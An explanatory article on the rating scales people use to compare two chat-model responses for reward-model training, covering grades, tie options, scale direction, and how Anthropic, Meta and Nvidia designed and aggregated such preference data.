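# Ordinal Scales for Comparing Two Model Responses: Grades, Ties and Direction

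## The comparison task and the parts of a rating scale

Companies that train chat models pay people to read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and often how much better. The rater answers on a comparison scale, which is an ordered set of answers running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Scales differ in how many answers they have (some have two, some eight), whether the rater can call the responses equal, and which response the high numbers stand for. Developers use the answers as training data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards responses that people prefer.

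### One annotation from start to finish

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a Nvidia dataset in which raters compare two responses to the same prompt. A rater first scores each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then picks one of seven options to compare the two and writes a justification. Six of the options form an ordered scale with no zero: −3 if Response 1 is much better, −2 if it is better, −1 if it is slightly better, and 1, 2 and 3 if Response 2 is slightly better, better or much better. The seventh option, coded −100, is for pairs in which neither response is valid.

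Three to five people judged each pair independently, and the Nvidia team combined their answers into one. The team kept the three answers closest together and rounded their mean to the nearest whole number. If those three answers spanned more than two points, the team discarded the pair. For example, answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. This rule removed 10% of the tasks. Answers of −1, −1 and 1 are close enough to pass, but their mean rounds to 0, which no individual rater could choose. The team found a 0 on 22% of the samples and also excluded those from training, which left 7,118 pairs.

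*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) represents each comparison as four items: the prompt, the two responses and the feedback z. Only z records what the raters thought of the responses, and it can contain very little information. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of long research reports using two buttons, one for each report. The researchers encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair, collected at least three votes per pair and stored the majority choice. The annotators also wrote a few sentences of explanation, which the researchers used for auditing but not for training.

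Developers then train a reward model on these records. A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a number, the response's score. Nobody tells it what the scores should be. It has to find scores that fit the comparisons, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of the two responses and d for the difference s(A) − s(B). Then

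P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of d. For a difference of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.368, and 1 divided by 1.368 is about 0.73. So if A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the difference.

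Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices more probable. It minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If a rater preferred A, the loss is 0.31 when the model scores A one point above B and 1.31 when it scores A one point below, and the larger loss leads to a larger correction. Once the reward model is good enough, developers use its scores to steer the language model, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many responses and keeping the one with the top score.

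In its plain form, the formula gives the same loss whether the rater thought A was barely better or far better. To use it, a developer has to binarise the data, keeping which response the rater preferred and discarding how strongly. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers who had collected eight levels of preference binarised them before training.

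### Why people compare as well as score

Comparison tasks show people two responses together, although asking for a mark on one response at a time would be simpler. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they assign a value to one alone, and the designers of comparison tasks still rely on this observation. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) assumes that comparison is more reliable, and cites studies in which it made teachers' marking of student writing more consistent. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives a more practical reason for comparing: annotators often do not know how to put a number on a response, even when the scale has only a few points.

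The assumption holds up reasonably well where researchers have checked it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Each group of five experts judged the same 50 paintings both ways. Experts agreed more closely on the rankings derived from comparisons than on those derived from ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings), and the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. The study tested only paintings, however, so the result may not apply to text.

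Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, gave 51 lawyers legal documents that a language model had written to three levels of quality. On some tasks the lawyers compared documents in pairs, and on others they marked each document against an expert's checklist. The comparisons favoured the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the checklist marks. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for the checklist. But the better documents were also longer. From returning lawyers' judgments of 300 pairs in which the weaker document was the longer one, *JudgmentBench* estimates that about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. That estimate assumes that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it. A checklist is also more elaborate than a mark from 1 to 5, so the study is only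 indirect evidence against simple marks.

Comparisons also pick up differences that marks miss, because two responses can both earn a 3 on a five-point scale and one can still be preferable. When two responses in the Nvidia data had the same helpfulness score, Wang and colleagues still found a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences surely reflect finer discrimination, but others may reflect that one response was more correct or less wordy, since helpfulness was only one of the five qualities on the form. Overall, the preference and the difference in helpfulness were closely correlated, at 0.90.

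*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, choices between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an allowed answer. It then converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 against a 4 counted as a preference for the response rated 5. Over 500 human comparisons, the two methods gave the same answer only 40.6% of the time.

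The conflict between ratings and direct choices is milder than the headline result suggests, because most of the disagreements involved a tie. The ratings favoured one response and the direct choice favoured the other in 14.2% of the comparisons. In another 45%, one method gave "equal" and the other favoured a response. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well people agree with each other on direct choices, giving half a point when only one of the two answers was "equal", and got 62.7%. Scoring their table of ratings against choices the same way gives about 63% agreement. The two figures are not quite comparable, since one of them sets a single rater against the majority of three others. Still, changing the method seems to have changed the answers about as much as changing the person did.

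The feedback method affected the finished systems, at least when people judged them by direct choice. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by direct choice, the system built on choices improved on the base model by 11.2 percentage points and the system built on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were nearly equal, at roughly 4 and 5 points.

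Ratings can show how good an item is overall, which no number of comparisons can establish. If A beats B, both may be excellent or both may be dreadful. Zhao and colleagues took the order of the paintings from comparisons and set the overall level using the paintings on which their experts' ratings agreed. A Bradley-Terry reward model also leaves the overall level undetermined, because its formula uses only the differences between scores.

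### Side, strength, tie, wording and direction

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chat models use what they remember about a user, has a scale with five answers: "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". An answer such as "B slightly better" has two parts, a side (B) and a strength grade ("slightly"). The middle answer is the tie option and has neither part. Without it, the scale would be a forced choice, in which every valid answer names a side. The Nvidia scale is a forced choice. A rater who picks its "neither response is valid" option is refusing the comparison rather than reporting a tie, and the option has no position between −1 and 1.

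The wording of the grades is a separate decision from their number. Raters for Llama 2, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023, chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". Nvidia's top grade was "much better". It is unclear whether "much" means more or less than "significantly", so raters have to guess. Liu and colleagues propose defining "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would prefer that response, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. This gives the words a fixed value, but it asks raters to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own.

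A scale also has a direction, which depends on which response is at each end and whether the question asks for the better response or the worse one. The numbers alone don't show the direction. In the Nvidia data, a 3 means that Response 2 is much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses positive levels when the first response wins, so a 3 there means that the first response is better. Anyone who combines data from the two scales without flipping the signs on one of them will train a reward model on some reversed preferences.

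### Counting the answers

Names like "four-point scale" are a poor guide to how many answers a rater can give. On the Llama 2 scale, the rater first chooses a response and then picks one of four labels, such as "significantly better". Each label can apply to either A or B, so she has eight possible answers, as many as on a single eight-point line from A to B like the one in Lambert's textbook. Liu and colleagues describe another scale with four labels: "better than", "slightly better", "slightly worse" and "worse than". Each of these labels already indicates which response is better, so the rater has only four possible answers.

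Scales should be compared by their number of ordered outcomes, meaning all the distinct answers a rater can give. This is twice the number of strength grades, since each grade can favor either response, plus one if there is a tie option.

| Scale | Strength grades on each side | Tie option | Ordered outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer Report 1 / Prefer Report 2 | 1 | no | 2 |
| Better, same, worse | 1 | yes | 3 |
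| Better, slightly better, slightly worse, worse | 2 | no | 4 |
| A much better to B much better, with "about the same" | 2 | yes | 5 |
| Nvidia's −3 to 3 without zero | 3 | no | 6 |
| Llama 2: choose, then grade on four labels | 4 | no | 8 |
| Eight-point line from A to B | 4 | no | 8 |

The table lists six outcomes for Nvidia's scale, although Nvidia's form has seven options. The table omits "neither response is valid" because that option can't be ordered relative to the other six.

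The last two rows have the same count but describe different tasks. The line from A to B is a one-step design, in which the rater picks a point on the line. The Llama 2 procedure is a two-step design, in which she first chooses a response and then judges the margin. A developer can store both kinds of answer in the same eight codes, but raters may not use each code equally often under the two designs.

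Readers also can't tell from the term "Likert scale" what kind of scale a paper on language models used, so they have to check the answer options. The name comes from Rensis Likert's 1932 work on measuring attitudes, and many people know it from surveys that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Bansal and colleagues use it for ratings of a single response from 1 to 7, and Wang and colleagues use it for marks from 1 to 5. Afsharrad and colleagues use it for a graded comparison of two responses. Lambert uses it for both a five-point comparison with a tie and an eight-point comparison without one.

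### From a felt difference to an answer

A standard picture of how a rater chooses between "slightly better" and "much better" comes from the statistics of ordered categories. The rater reads the two responses and feels a difference between them, which can take any value, positive if she leans to A and negative if she leans to B. The feeling is noisy, and might vary from day to day and from one rater to another. To answer, she compares it with a set of thresholds that divide the range of possible feelings into one interval for each outcome on the scale, so a scale with five outcomes needs four thresholds.

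In this example, a five-outcome scale has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a rater compares the same two responses on different occasions. On average she perceives A as better by 1.0, but noise shifts this difference each time. When the noise adds 0.2, she perceives a difference of 1.2, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and answers "A slightly better". When it subtracts 0.7, she perceives a difference of 0.3 and answers "about the same". If it added 0.8, she would perceive a difference of 1.8 and answer "A much better".

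If the noise has the same spread as in the Bradley-Terry model, the rater says "A much better" about 38% of the time, "A slightly better" 24%, "about the same" 20%, "B slightly better" 11% and "B much better" 8% (figures are rounded). If a single threshold at zero replaces all four, she picks A whenever the felt difference is positive, which happens 73% of the time, as in the worked example for the reward model. The Bradley-Terry model is this two-outcome version of the threshold picture. Afsharrad and colleagues build on the threshold picture by using a formula called the ordered logit to let a reward model learn its thresholds from graded data.

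Nobody observes a felt difference, so this picture is a model of the rater rather than a finding about her. It also counts both a rater's own wavering and disagreement between raters as noise. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, using a scale that included strong and weak preferences. On some pairs, the judgements spread almost evenly over all the options. That pattern could come from raters who wavered or from 25 people with firm and opposite tastes.

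In this picture, the side a rater chooses and the strength she reports depend on different thresholds. Suppose a second rater feels exactly what the first one feels but uses strong words less readily, so her outer thresholds are at −2.5 and 2.5. For the same pair, both raters choose A 62% of the time, but the first says "much better" in 38% of cases and the second in 18%.

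## Scales used to collect human feedback on language models

The best-documented scales for collecting training data all force a choice between the two responses, with three or four strength grades on each side. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the scale Anthropic used in 2022 for an early chat assistant. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's scale, and Meta kept most of it for the text data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Wang and colleagues took the idea of forcing a choice from Anthropic and Meta when they designed the Nvidia scale in the worked example above. Nvidia reused that scale for a larger dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

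These five scales all leave out the tie, but they come from only three companies, and three of the five are openly based on an earlier one. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that leaving out the tie works best.

| Design | Wording of the answers | Ordered outcomes | Tie option | Steps | Raters per pair | What training did with the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022, from Bai and colleagues | Buttons marked A or B, with small letters near the middle | 8 | no | one | 1 | Dropped the weakest grade and binarised the rest |
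| Llama 2, 2023, from Touvron and colleagues | "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", "negligibly better/ unsure" | 8 | no | two | not given | Used all four grades |
| Llama 3 text data, 2024, from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", "marginally better" | 8 | no | two | not given | Kept the top two grades and dropped the others |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024, from Wang and colleagues | "much better", "better", "slightly better", plus "Neither response is valid" | 6 | no | one | 3 to 5 | Tried ignoring it and two ways of using it |
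| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025, from Wang and colleagues | Same as in 2024 | 6 | no | one | 3 to 5 | Gave stronger preferences more weight |

The count of eight for Anthropic comes from Lambert. Meta does not say how many raters judged each pair, but Touvron and colleagues mention that raters agreed more often when one response was clearly better, so at least some pairs must have had more than one rater. None of the three companies explains why it chose three grades or four.

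### Anthropic's row of buttons

Anthropic's crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn the model produced two responses, and the worker pressed one of a row of buttons to show which was more helpful and honest. That press also selected the response from which the conversation continued. In a separate red-teaming task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. A conversation typically contained about four comparisons. The first stage of collection produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

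The instructions refer to the weakest answers as "the small A or small B", so workers had to decide for themselves how much better a response should be to earn a larger letter. Bai and colleagues told workers to press a button near the middle when two responses seemed equally good or bad, and said this would help to avoid teaching the model bad behaviour. It could help because the team left every comparison with the weakest grade out of the dataset. The small letters therefore served much like a tie option, except that workers still had to choose a side.

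The weakest grade must have covered more than ties, though. A worker who thought A was very slightly better would press the small A, and so might a worker who thought both responses were terrible. Anthropic discarded both judgements. It recorded only which response was preferred in the remaining ones and weighted them equally, and Bai and colleagues don't say why they ignored the other grades. Wang and colleagues describe the published dataset as over 160,000 pairs with a record of which response the worker preferred, so outside researchers can't use it to test whether the grades would have helped.

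Each comparison came from one person, who had also written the prompts. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review each other's conversations, but found that agreement between the writer and the reviewer was a poor guide to a conversation's quality. Workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the responses were harder to choose between. The team instead selected workers by spot-checking their writing, conjecturing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge responses well.

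When the team made this selection, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. In the threshold picture, each worker has her own point at which a small A becomes a larger one, and here that point also determined which comparisons Anthropic kept. If a few of these workers were reluctant to use the larger letters, the dataset would have lost many of their real preferences, and if they used the larger letters freely, it would have kept many near-ties.

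Late in the project, Anthropic let some workers edit a response. When a worker did so, the team stored a comparison between the edited version and the original instead of her choice between the two model responses, and assumed that the edit was an improvement. These pairs made up less than 10% of the data from that phase, but they have no strength grade.

Bai and colleagues explain their general approach more fully than their scale. They wanted the task to be as intuitive and familiar as possible, and let workers define "helpful" and "harmful" largely for themselves. They hoped that varied data and many people's judgement would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

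### Meta's choice followed by a grade

Llama 2 raters wrote their own prompts, then chose between two responses and graded how strongly they preferred the one they chose. Meta drew the responses from two versions of the model and varied the randomness of the output to make them more diverse. It collected new comparisons every week, for a total of more than 1.4 million.

Touvron and colleagues say they asked raters to compare two responses because this let Meta collect the most diverse set of prompts. They don't explain how. Since the raters wrote the prompts themselves, quick judgements may have left them more time to write new ones. The team says other methods are worth considering but leaves them for later work. It doesn't explain why raters had to choose one response over the other.

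The full name of the bottom grade was "negligibly better/ unsure", which combines two different states of mind. If two responses are identical except for a typo in B, a rater can be certain that A is better and that the difference is negligible. Another rater, given two long proofs she can't follow, may have no idea which is right. She has to choose the same grade, even though one proof might be far better than the other. A reward model that treats every such answer as a sign of a small difference will be wrong about the proofs.

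For Llama 3, Meta changed the label to "marginally better", which refers only to the size of the difference. This makes the scale more coherent but leaves an unsure rater with no label that fits. She probably picks the weakest grade anyway, in which case she is still unsure but the label no longer reflects it.

Meta also changed how it used the grades. Touvron and colleagues used all four to set how far apart the reward model's two scores should be. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs that raters had marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest as too similar. This excluded the two weakest grades, which made up four of the eight answers a rater could give. Anthropic had dropped only its weakest grade.

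When collecting safety data for Llama 2, Meta recorded whether each response was safe separately from which one the rater preferred, because a preference alone doesn't show whether either response is safe. A rater who called one of two unsafe responses "significantly better" might only have meant that it was much less dangerous. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs and both were safe in 47%. In the remaining 18%, only one was safe and the rater preferred it.

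Meta excluded any pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Touvron and colleagues explain that they believe people will also prefer the safer response. This is an odd justification, since in every excluded pair a person had preferred the unsafe one. Excluding these pairs may still be sensible for a company that wants a safe model, but it means Meta's policy could overrule a rater's choice between the two responses.

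Llama 3 raters could also improve the response they had chosen by rewriting it or asking the model to refine it. Some prompts therefore have three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. As at Anthropic, the edited response seems to rank first because editing is assumed to have improved it.

Meta used editing differently for conversations in which Llama 3 called tools such as a search engine. Raters stated a preference between two messages, but if both had major problems, they could edit one and continue the conversation from the corrected version. Nvidia's raters instead reject such a pair by choosing "Neither response is valid".

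*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions "7-scale ratings" for Llama 3's image data, which could describe at least two designs. The seven answers could be three grades on each side with a tie in the middle, or six graded answers and an option to reject the pair, as on Nvidia's form. A developer who wanted to copy the scale would have to guess which design was used, and a tie needs different treatment from a rejected pair.

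### Nvidia's definitions

Nvidia's guidelines for raters define each grade and rank the qualities that should decide a comparison: following the instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity.

"Much better" applies if only one response is correct, if only one follows all the instructions, or if the two differ greatly in readability. "Better" applies if both responses are correct and do as the prompt asks, but one is clearer or better formatted. It also covers some pairs in which both responses have flaws and one has worse flaws. "Slightly better" is for minor differences and matters of taste, and a rater should use it only if the responses follow the instructions equally well and are equally correct.

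The guidelines include an example of each grade. For "much better", the prompt asks for ways to increase oxygen emissions, in a list marked with lower-case letters starting from d. One response complies. The other uses capital letters and recommends exercise, in the mistaken belief that breathing harder adds oxygen to the air. Few people would dispute that grade, but the example of "better" is less convincing, and another careful rater might well have chosen "slightly better". It compares two short paragraphs on the benefits of renewable energy, and the sample justification is only that one "could consider" the first to be better because it discusses the transition from fossil fuels.

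Under these definitions, a grade depends on the kind of difference as well as its size. Suppose two long answers are equally useful, but one has a wrong date. A rater might feel that the difference is small, while the rule about correctness points towards "much better". In the threshold picture, a rater turns one overall feeling into a grade, but a rater who follows Nvidia's guidelines is also applying rules. Shared rules probably make raters more consistent with one another, but they also make it harder to treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3.

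Under Nvidia's rule for near-ties, raters should prefer the shorter of two responses that are otherwise equal, and use their own judgement only if the lengths also match. Without this rule, raters facing a tie would presumably split, and their answers would often average to 0 and drop out of training. With it, they should all choose the shorter response, so the pair enters the training data as a unanimous "slightly better", even though the raters may have agreed only on which response was shorter. This could be useful, since reward models often learn to favour longer responses, but some of the mild preferences in the data may come from the rule and not from the raters' taste.

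Nvidia is also the only one of the three companies to give a reason for forcing a choice. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop raters from staying neutral and to make them look harder for small differences.

The option to reject a pair is for serious failures. In Nvidia's example, the prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. The responses give 8 p.m. and 10 p.m., and the right answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Training on a preference for 10 p.m. would be pointless, even though a rater could argue that it is closer to the right answer.

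Nvidia handled rejections differently in its two datasets. In 2024 the team ignored individual answers that called a pair invalid and used the remaining answers. Partly for this reason, less than 10% of the pairs had fewer than three usable answers. In 2025 the team removed a pair if even one rater answered "Neither response is valid". The same scale can therefore produce different data, because the newer rule lets one strict rater exclude a pair that the older rule would have kept.

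The 2025 scale is otherwise the same, but the raters changed a great deal. Wang and colleagues collected 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as in 2024, from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge multilingual responses. They could search the internet but not use language models, and they justified each choice in one or two sentences.

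Nvidia adapted the guidelines to the subject. For code, raters also considered whether a response had enough comments and followed established style. For languages other than English, they penalised responses written in the wrong language. The same grade therefore has a somewhat different meaning depending on the subject.

### How six answers become seven levels

People often describe the Nvidia data as having seven levels, from −3 to 3, because averaging several raters' answers can produce a 0. The rules for combining the answers determine what a 0 means.

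On this scale, two answers on opposite sides are at least two points apart, because −1 and 1 are the closest such pair. Three answers that disagree about which response is better can therefore pass Nvidia's two-point limit only if all of them are "slightly better", so they must be either −1, −1 and 1, or −1, 1 and 1. Their mean is a third of a point from zero and rounds to 0. If all three answers are on the same side, the mean is at least one point from zero and can't round to 0.

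Wherever there are three usable answers, a 0 means that the raters split two to one over a slight preference. Some of them may have thought the responses were equal, but the 0 doesn't show that, and a developer who treated the zeros as ties would be training a model on an answer that no rater gave. This mistake is easy to make with the 2025 dataset because Wang and colleagues released the zeros but left them out of their own training.

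The same reasoning shows that every comparison with three usable answers and a value other than 0 has three raters who chose the same response. This doesn't establish strong agreement among all the raters, because Nvidia selected those three answers for being close together. Suppose that five people judge a pair. Three say that Response 2 is slightly better, and two say that Response 1 is much better. The three closest answers are 1, 1 and 1, so Nvidia records the comparison as 1. The average of all five answers is −0.6, which would have favoured Response 1. Nvidia's rule follows the majority here, which is defensible, but the final value doesn't show how many raters disagreed or how strongly.

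### Scales that allow a tie

Scales with a tie option are common when people compare finished systems. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses from two models, users can vote for a tie but can't grade how strongly they prefer a response. The 2023 evaluation of Tülu, a family of open chat models, and the 2026 study of chat models' memory described above both used five options, with two grades on each side and a tie between them.

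The purpose of the comparison may explain why these designs differ from the ones in the table. In an evaluation, a tie is useful because the developer will want to know if users can't tell a cheap model from an expensive one on most prompts. A reward model, however, learns from which response won, and the plain Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. A company that plans to binarise its data therefore has less reason to collect ties, even if raters would like to report them.

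Chat applications now collect simple preferences from their users too. Lambert illustrates how noisy such data can be with an example from ChatGPT, which once showed him two responses with nearly the same content. Whether a company uses these choices for training or only for evaluation depends on the application. Other interfaces don't use comparisons. On the Allen Institute for AI's public demonstration site, for instance, users give a single response a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

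### What developers leave out

Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The two Nvidia datasets are the largest recent releases of such data. It is also not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people rather than other AI systems. The scales in the table may therefore differ from those the leading companies use now.

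Some developers disclose a scale without enough detail to reproduce it. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a "5-scale rating system" that human raters used to compare several responses at once from Seed1.5-VL, a ByteDance model that processes images and text. This could mean that raters marked each response from 1 to 5, or that they chose among five degrees of preference, perhaps with a tie in the middle. The description doesn't give the wording of the answers, so a reader can't tell how many strength grades there were, if any.

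The ByteDance team does report that, to save time, existing reward models ranked the responses before the raters saw them, and the raters used those rankings as initial guidance. This may matter more than the number of grades. A rater who agrees with the suggested order may have reached the same view independently, or may have accepted it because the responses seemed close. A new reward model trained on these answers could repeat some of the old models' mistakes. Raters also picked the response that would need the least editing to correct or improve. This criterion is more concrete than "better", but it could favor a response with one serious error over a dull one that needs rewriting throughout.

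Commercial arrangements probably account for some of the secrecy. Lambert reports that contracts with data vendors often prohibit the buyer from releasing the results. These contracts may also discourage changes to the scale. In his example, a contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks, with the first weeks spent on calibration. A buyer whose software can't easily use the incoming data will struggle to correct problems before the contract ends, so keeping last year's scale is the safe choice, even if nobody has shown that it is the best one. Lambert also says that researchers have not studied well how small interface changes affect users.

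Even published comparisons tend to lose their original scale when developers combine them. Touvron and colleagues trained on Meta's own data and several public datasets. The public data included more than a million comparisons from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 176,625 from OpenAI's work on summarisation, and 13,333 from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web. In the combined collection, each comparison consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Those three items don't show whether the original rater used a scale with two options or eight, or whether she wanted to call it a tie.

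## Forced choice and the missing tie

A rater may want to call a comparison a tie for several reasons. She may think the responses are equally good, or she may be unable to tell which is better. Each response may be better in some respect, with no obvious way to weigh one merit against the other. Or both may be so bad that she doesn't care which wins.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example of nearly equal responses from Anthropic's published data. Someone asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the person is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. Another team had trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, and on average these scored the two responses 0.0027 points apart, which makes either response about equally likely to be the predicted choice. Anthropic's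 dataset still lists one response as the winner.

A developer should treat the other states differently. If a rater can't follow either of two proofs, the developer needs a mathematician. If one explanation of a tax rule is complete but dense, and another is clear but omits an exception, an accountant and a first-time filer may prefer different ones. If both responses give the wrong time in Singapore, as in Nvidia's example, the pair isn't worth training on.

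| What the rater thinks | Llama 2 | Nvidia | Better, same, worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | "negligibly better/ unsure", for either response | "slightly better", for the shorter response | Same |
| Can't tell | "negligibly better/ unsure", for either response | A guess, or skips the task | Same |
| Merits conflict | Picks a side, with any grade | Picks a side, guided by Nvidia's ranking of qualities | Same, or picks a side |
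| Both unacceptable | Picks a side, with any grade | "Neither response is valid" | Same |

The table lists the most likely answers under each design, since raters don't always follow instructions. None of the three designs distinguishes all four states, although Wang and colleagues mention that Nvidia's raters skipped some tasks they couldn't judge well. Raters can choose "same" in any of the four states, and the answer is stored under one code, so the developer can't learn what a rater meant just by adding a tie option.

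Classical statistical models of ties treat a tie as a sign that the two options are nearly equal. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that statisticians developed these models for settings where ties were a minority outcome between well-matched players. In that study's data, the null outcome is the most common one, and it can reflect a lack of salience as much as similarity. A form could offer separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell", but this would also give raters another way to avoid a difficult comparison.

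### The argument for forcing a choice

Nvidia left out the tie to discourage fence-sitting and encourage a closer look. For this to improve the training data, three things need to be true:

1. Many raters who would answer "tie" have a weak preference, or would find one if they looked harder.
2. Without a tie option, they report that preference instead of pressing a button at random.
3. The weak preferences are worth more to the reward model than the noise from raters who have no preference at all.

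The threshold picture partly supports the idea that ties hide weak preferences. In the earlier example with five outcomes, the rater answers "about the same" 20% of the time. She still leans towards A in 56% of those cases, so if she had to choose and followed her leaning, her answers would be slightly better than coin flips. In all other cases, she favours A 77% of the time. A tie option would therefore hide only a little information about this pair.

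Even this small gain assumes that she can tell which response she prefers when her preference is close to zero. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1967 model of ties by the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper, who thought that some judges cannot detect a small difference and declare a tie when the difference falls below a threshold. If such a judge has to choose, she will guess, because she has no weak preference to report.

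The argument for forcing a choice therefore depends on whether raters call ties because they are reluctant to choose or because they can't see a difference. Raters could also find a difference by looking harder, as Nvidia hoped. But a rater who searches two equally good answers for a reason to prefer one may settle on something trivial, and her justification will make the choice sound carefully considered.

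Nvidia's raters often had a consistent preference between responses with equal helpfulness scores. This is less convincing evidence that weak preferences are real than it seems, because raters with no preference would also appear consistent some of the time.

### What happens when indifferent raters guess

Suppose three raters think two responses are equally good, and each flips a coin between "Response 1 is slightly better" and "Response 2 is slightly better". All three agree in two of the eight equally likely results, or a quarter of the time, and Nvidia would train on that agreement as a slight preference even though no rater had one. The other three quarters of the time, the answers split two to one and produce one of the zeros that Nvidia drops.

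More raters make this worse, because Nvidia keeps only the three closest answers and so can discard the disagreement that extra raters reveal. If four raters each flip a coin, at least three match 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three always match, so every such pair looks unanimous in the training data.

If three indifferent raters had judged each pair with equal helpfulness scores, 25% of the pairs would have been consistent by chance, and the share would be higher with four or five raters. The observed 45.5% is above 25%, so some of the preferences may well be real, but groups of three, four and five raters who were all guessing could also produce it.

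The zeros, 22% of the samples, are not a reliable measure of ties either. In about a third of them, the two responses had received different helpfulness scores. For some of these pairs, raters presumably had real but opposite preferences, since one response can be more helpful and the other more concise.

We can roughly estimate how many lucky agreements went into training. Pairs that averaged to 0 and had equal helpfulness scores were about 15% of the dataset. If three raters guessed on each of these pairs, they would be the three quarters of guessed pairs on which raters failed to agree. The remaining quarter, about 5% of the dataset, would have gone into training as slight preferences. Slight preferences were 33% of the dataset, so about one in seven would be an accident. The true figure could be lower if raters had real preferences, or higher if many pairs had more than three raters.

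The share of zeros may also depend on who trains the raters. In Nvidia's 2025 dataset, ratings for languages other than English clustered around 0, while those for general questions, science and code had peaks near −2 and 2. One vendor supplied the raters for the multilingual questions and another supplied the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, although the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the responses closer in quality.

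Real raters who have no preference are unlikely to choose evenly at random. They may press the nearer button, or pick the longer response because it looks more thorough. If all three raters favour the response shown second, they will agree every time unless the developer varies the order between raters. Shuffling the order turns this position bias into random noise, but it doesn't remove a bias towards longer responses, because order doesn't affect length.

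### How raters use a tie when they have one

Raters differ greatly in how often they call a tie. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 15 painting experts could choose A, B or a tie, and their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties obscure real differences in quality.

This is some of the best evidence for Nvidia's worry about fence-sitting, because the experts were comparing the same kinds of objects on the same form. But it doesn't show that the experts who often called ties would have been closer to the consensus if forced to choose. They may have called ties because they found the paintings hard to judge, and then their forced answers would be poor too. Each expert also judged only one of three kinds of painting. If one kind had more evenly matched paintings, that alone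 would raise its experts' tie rates and lower their agreement.

On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, ties do seem to reflect how evenly matched the models are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% among pairs whose decisive votes were nearly even. Across all the pairs, the tie rate fell as one model's lead grew, with a correlation of −0.575. There would be no obvious reason for this pattern if users pressed the tie button mainly out of laziness.

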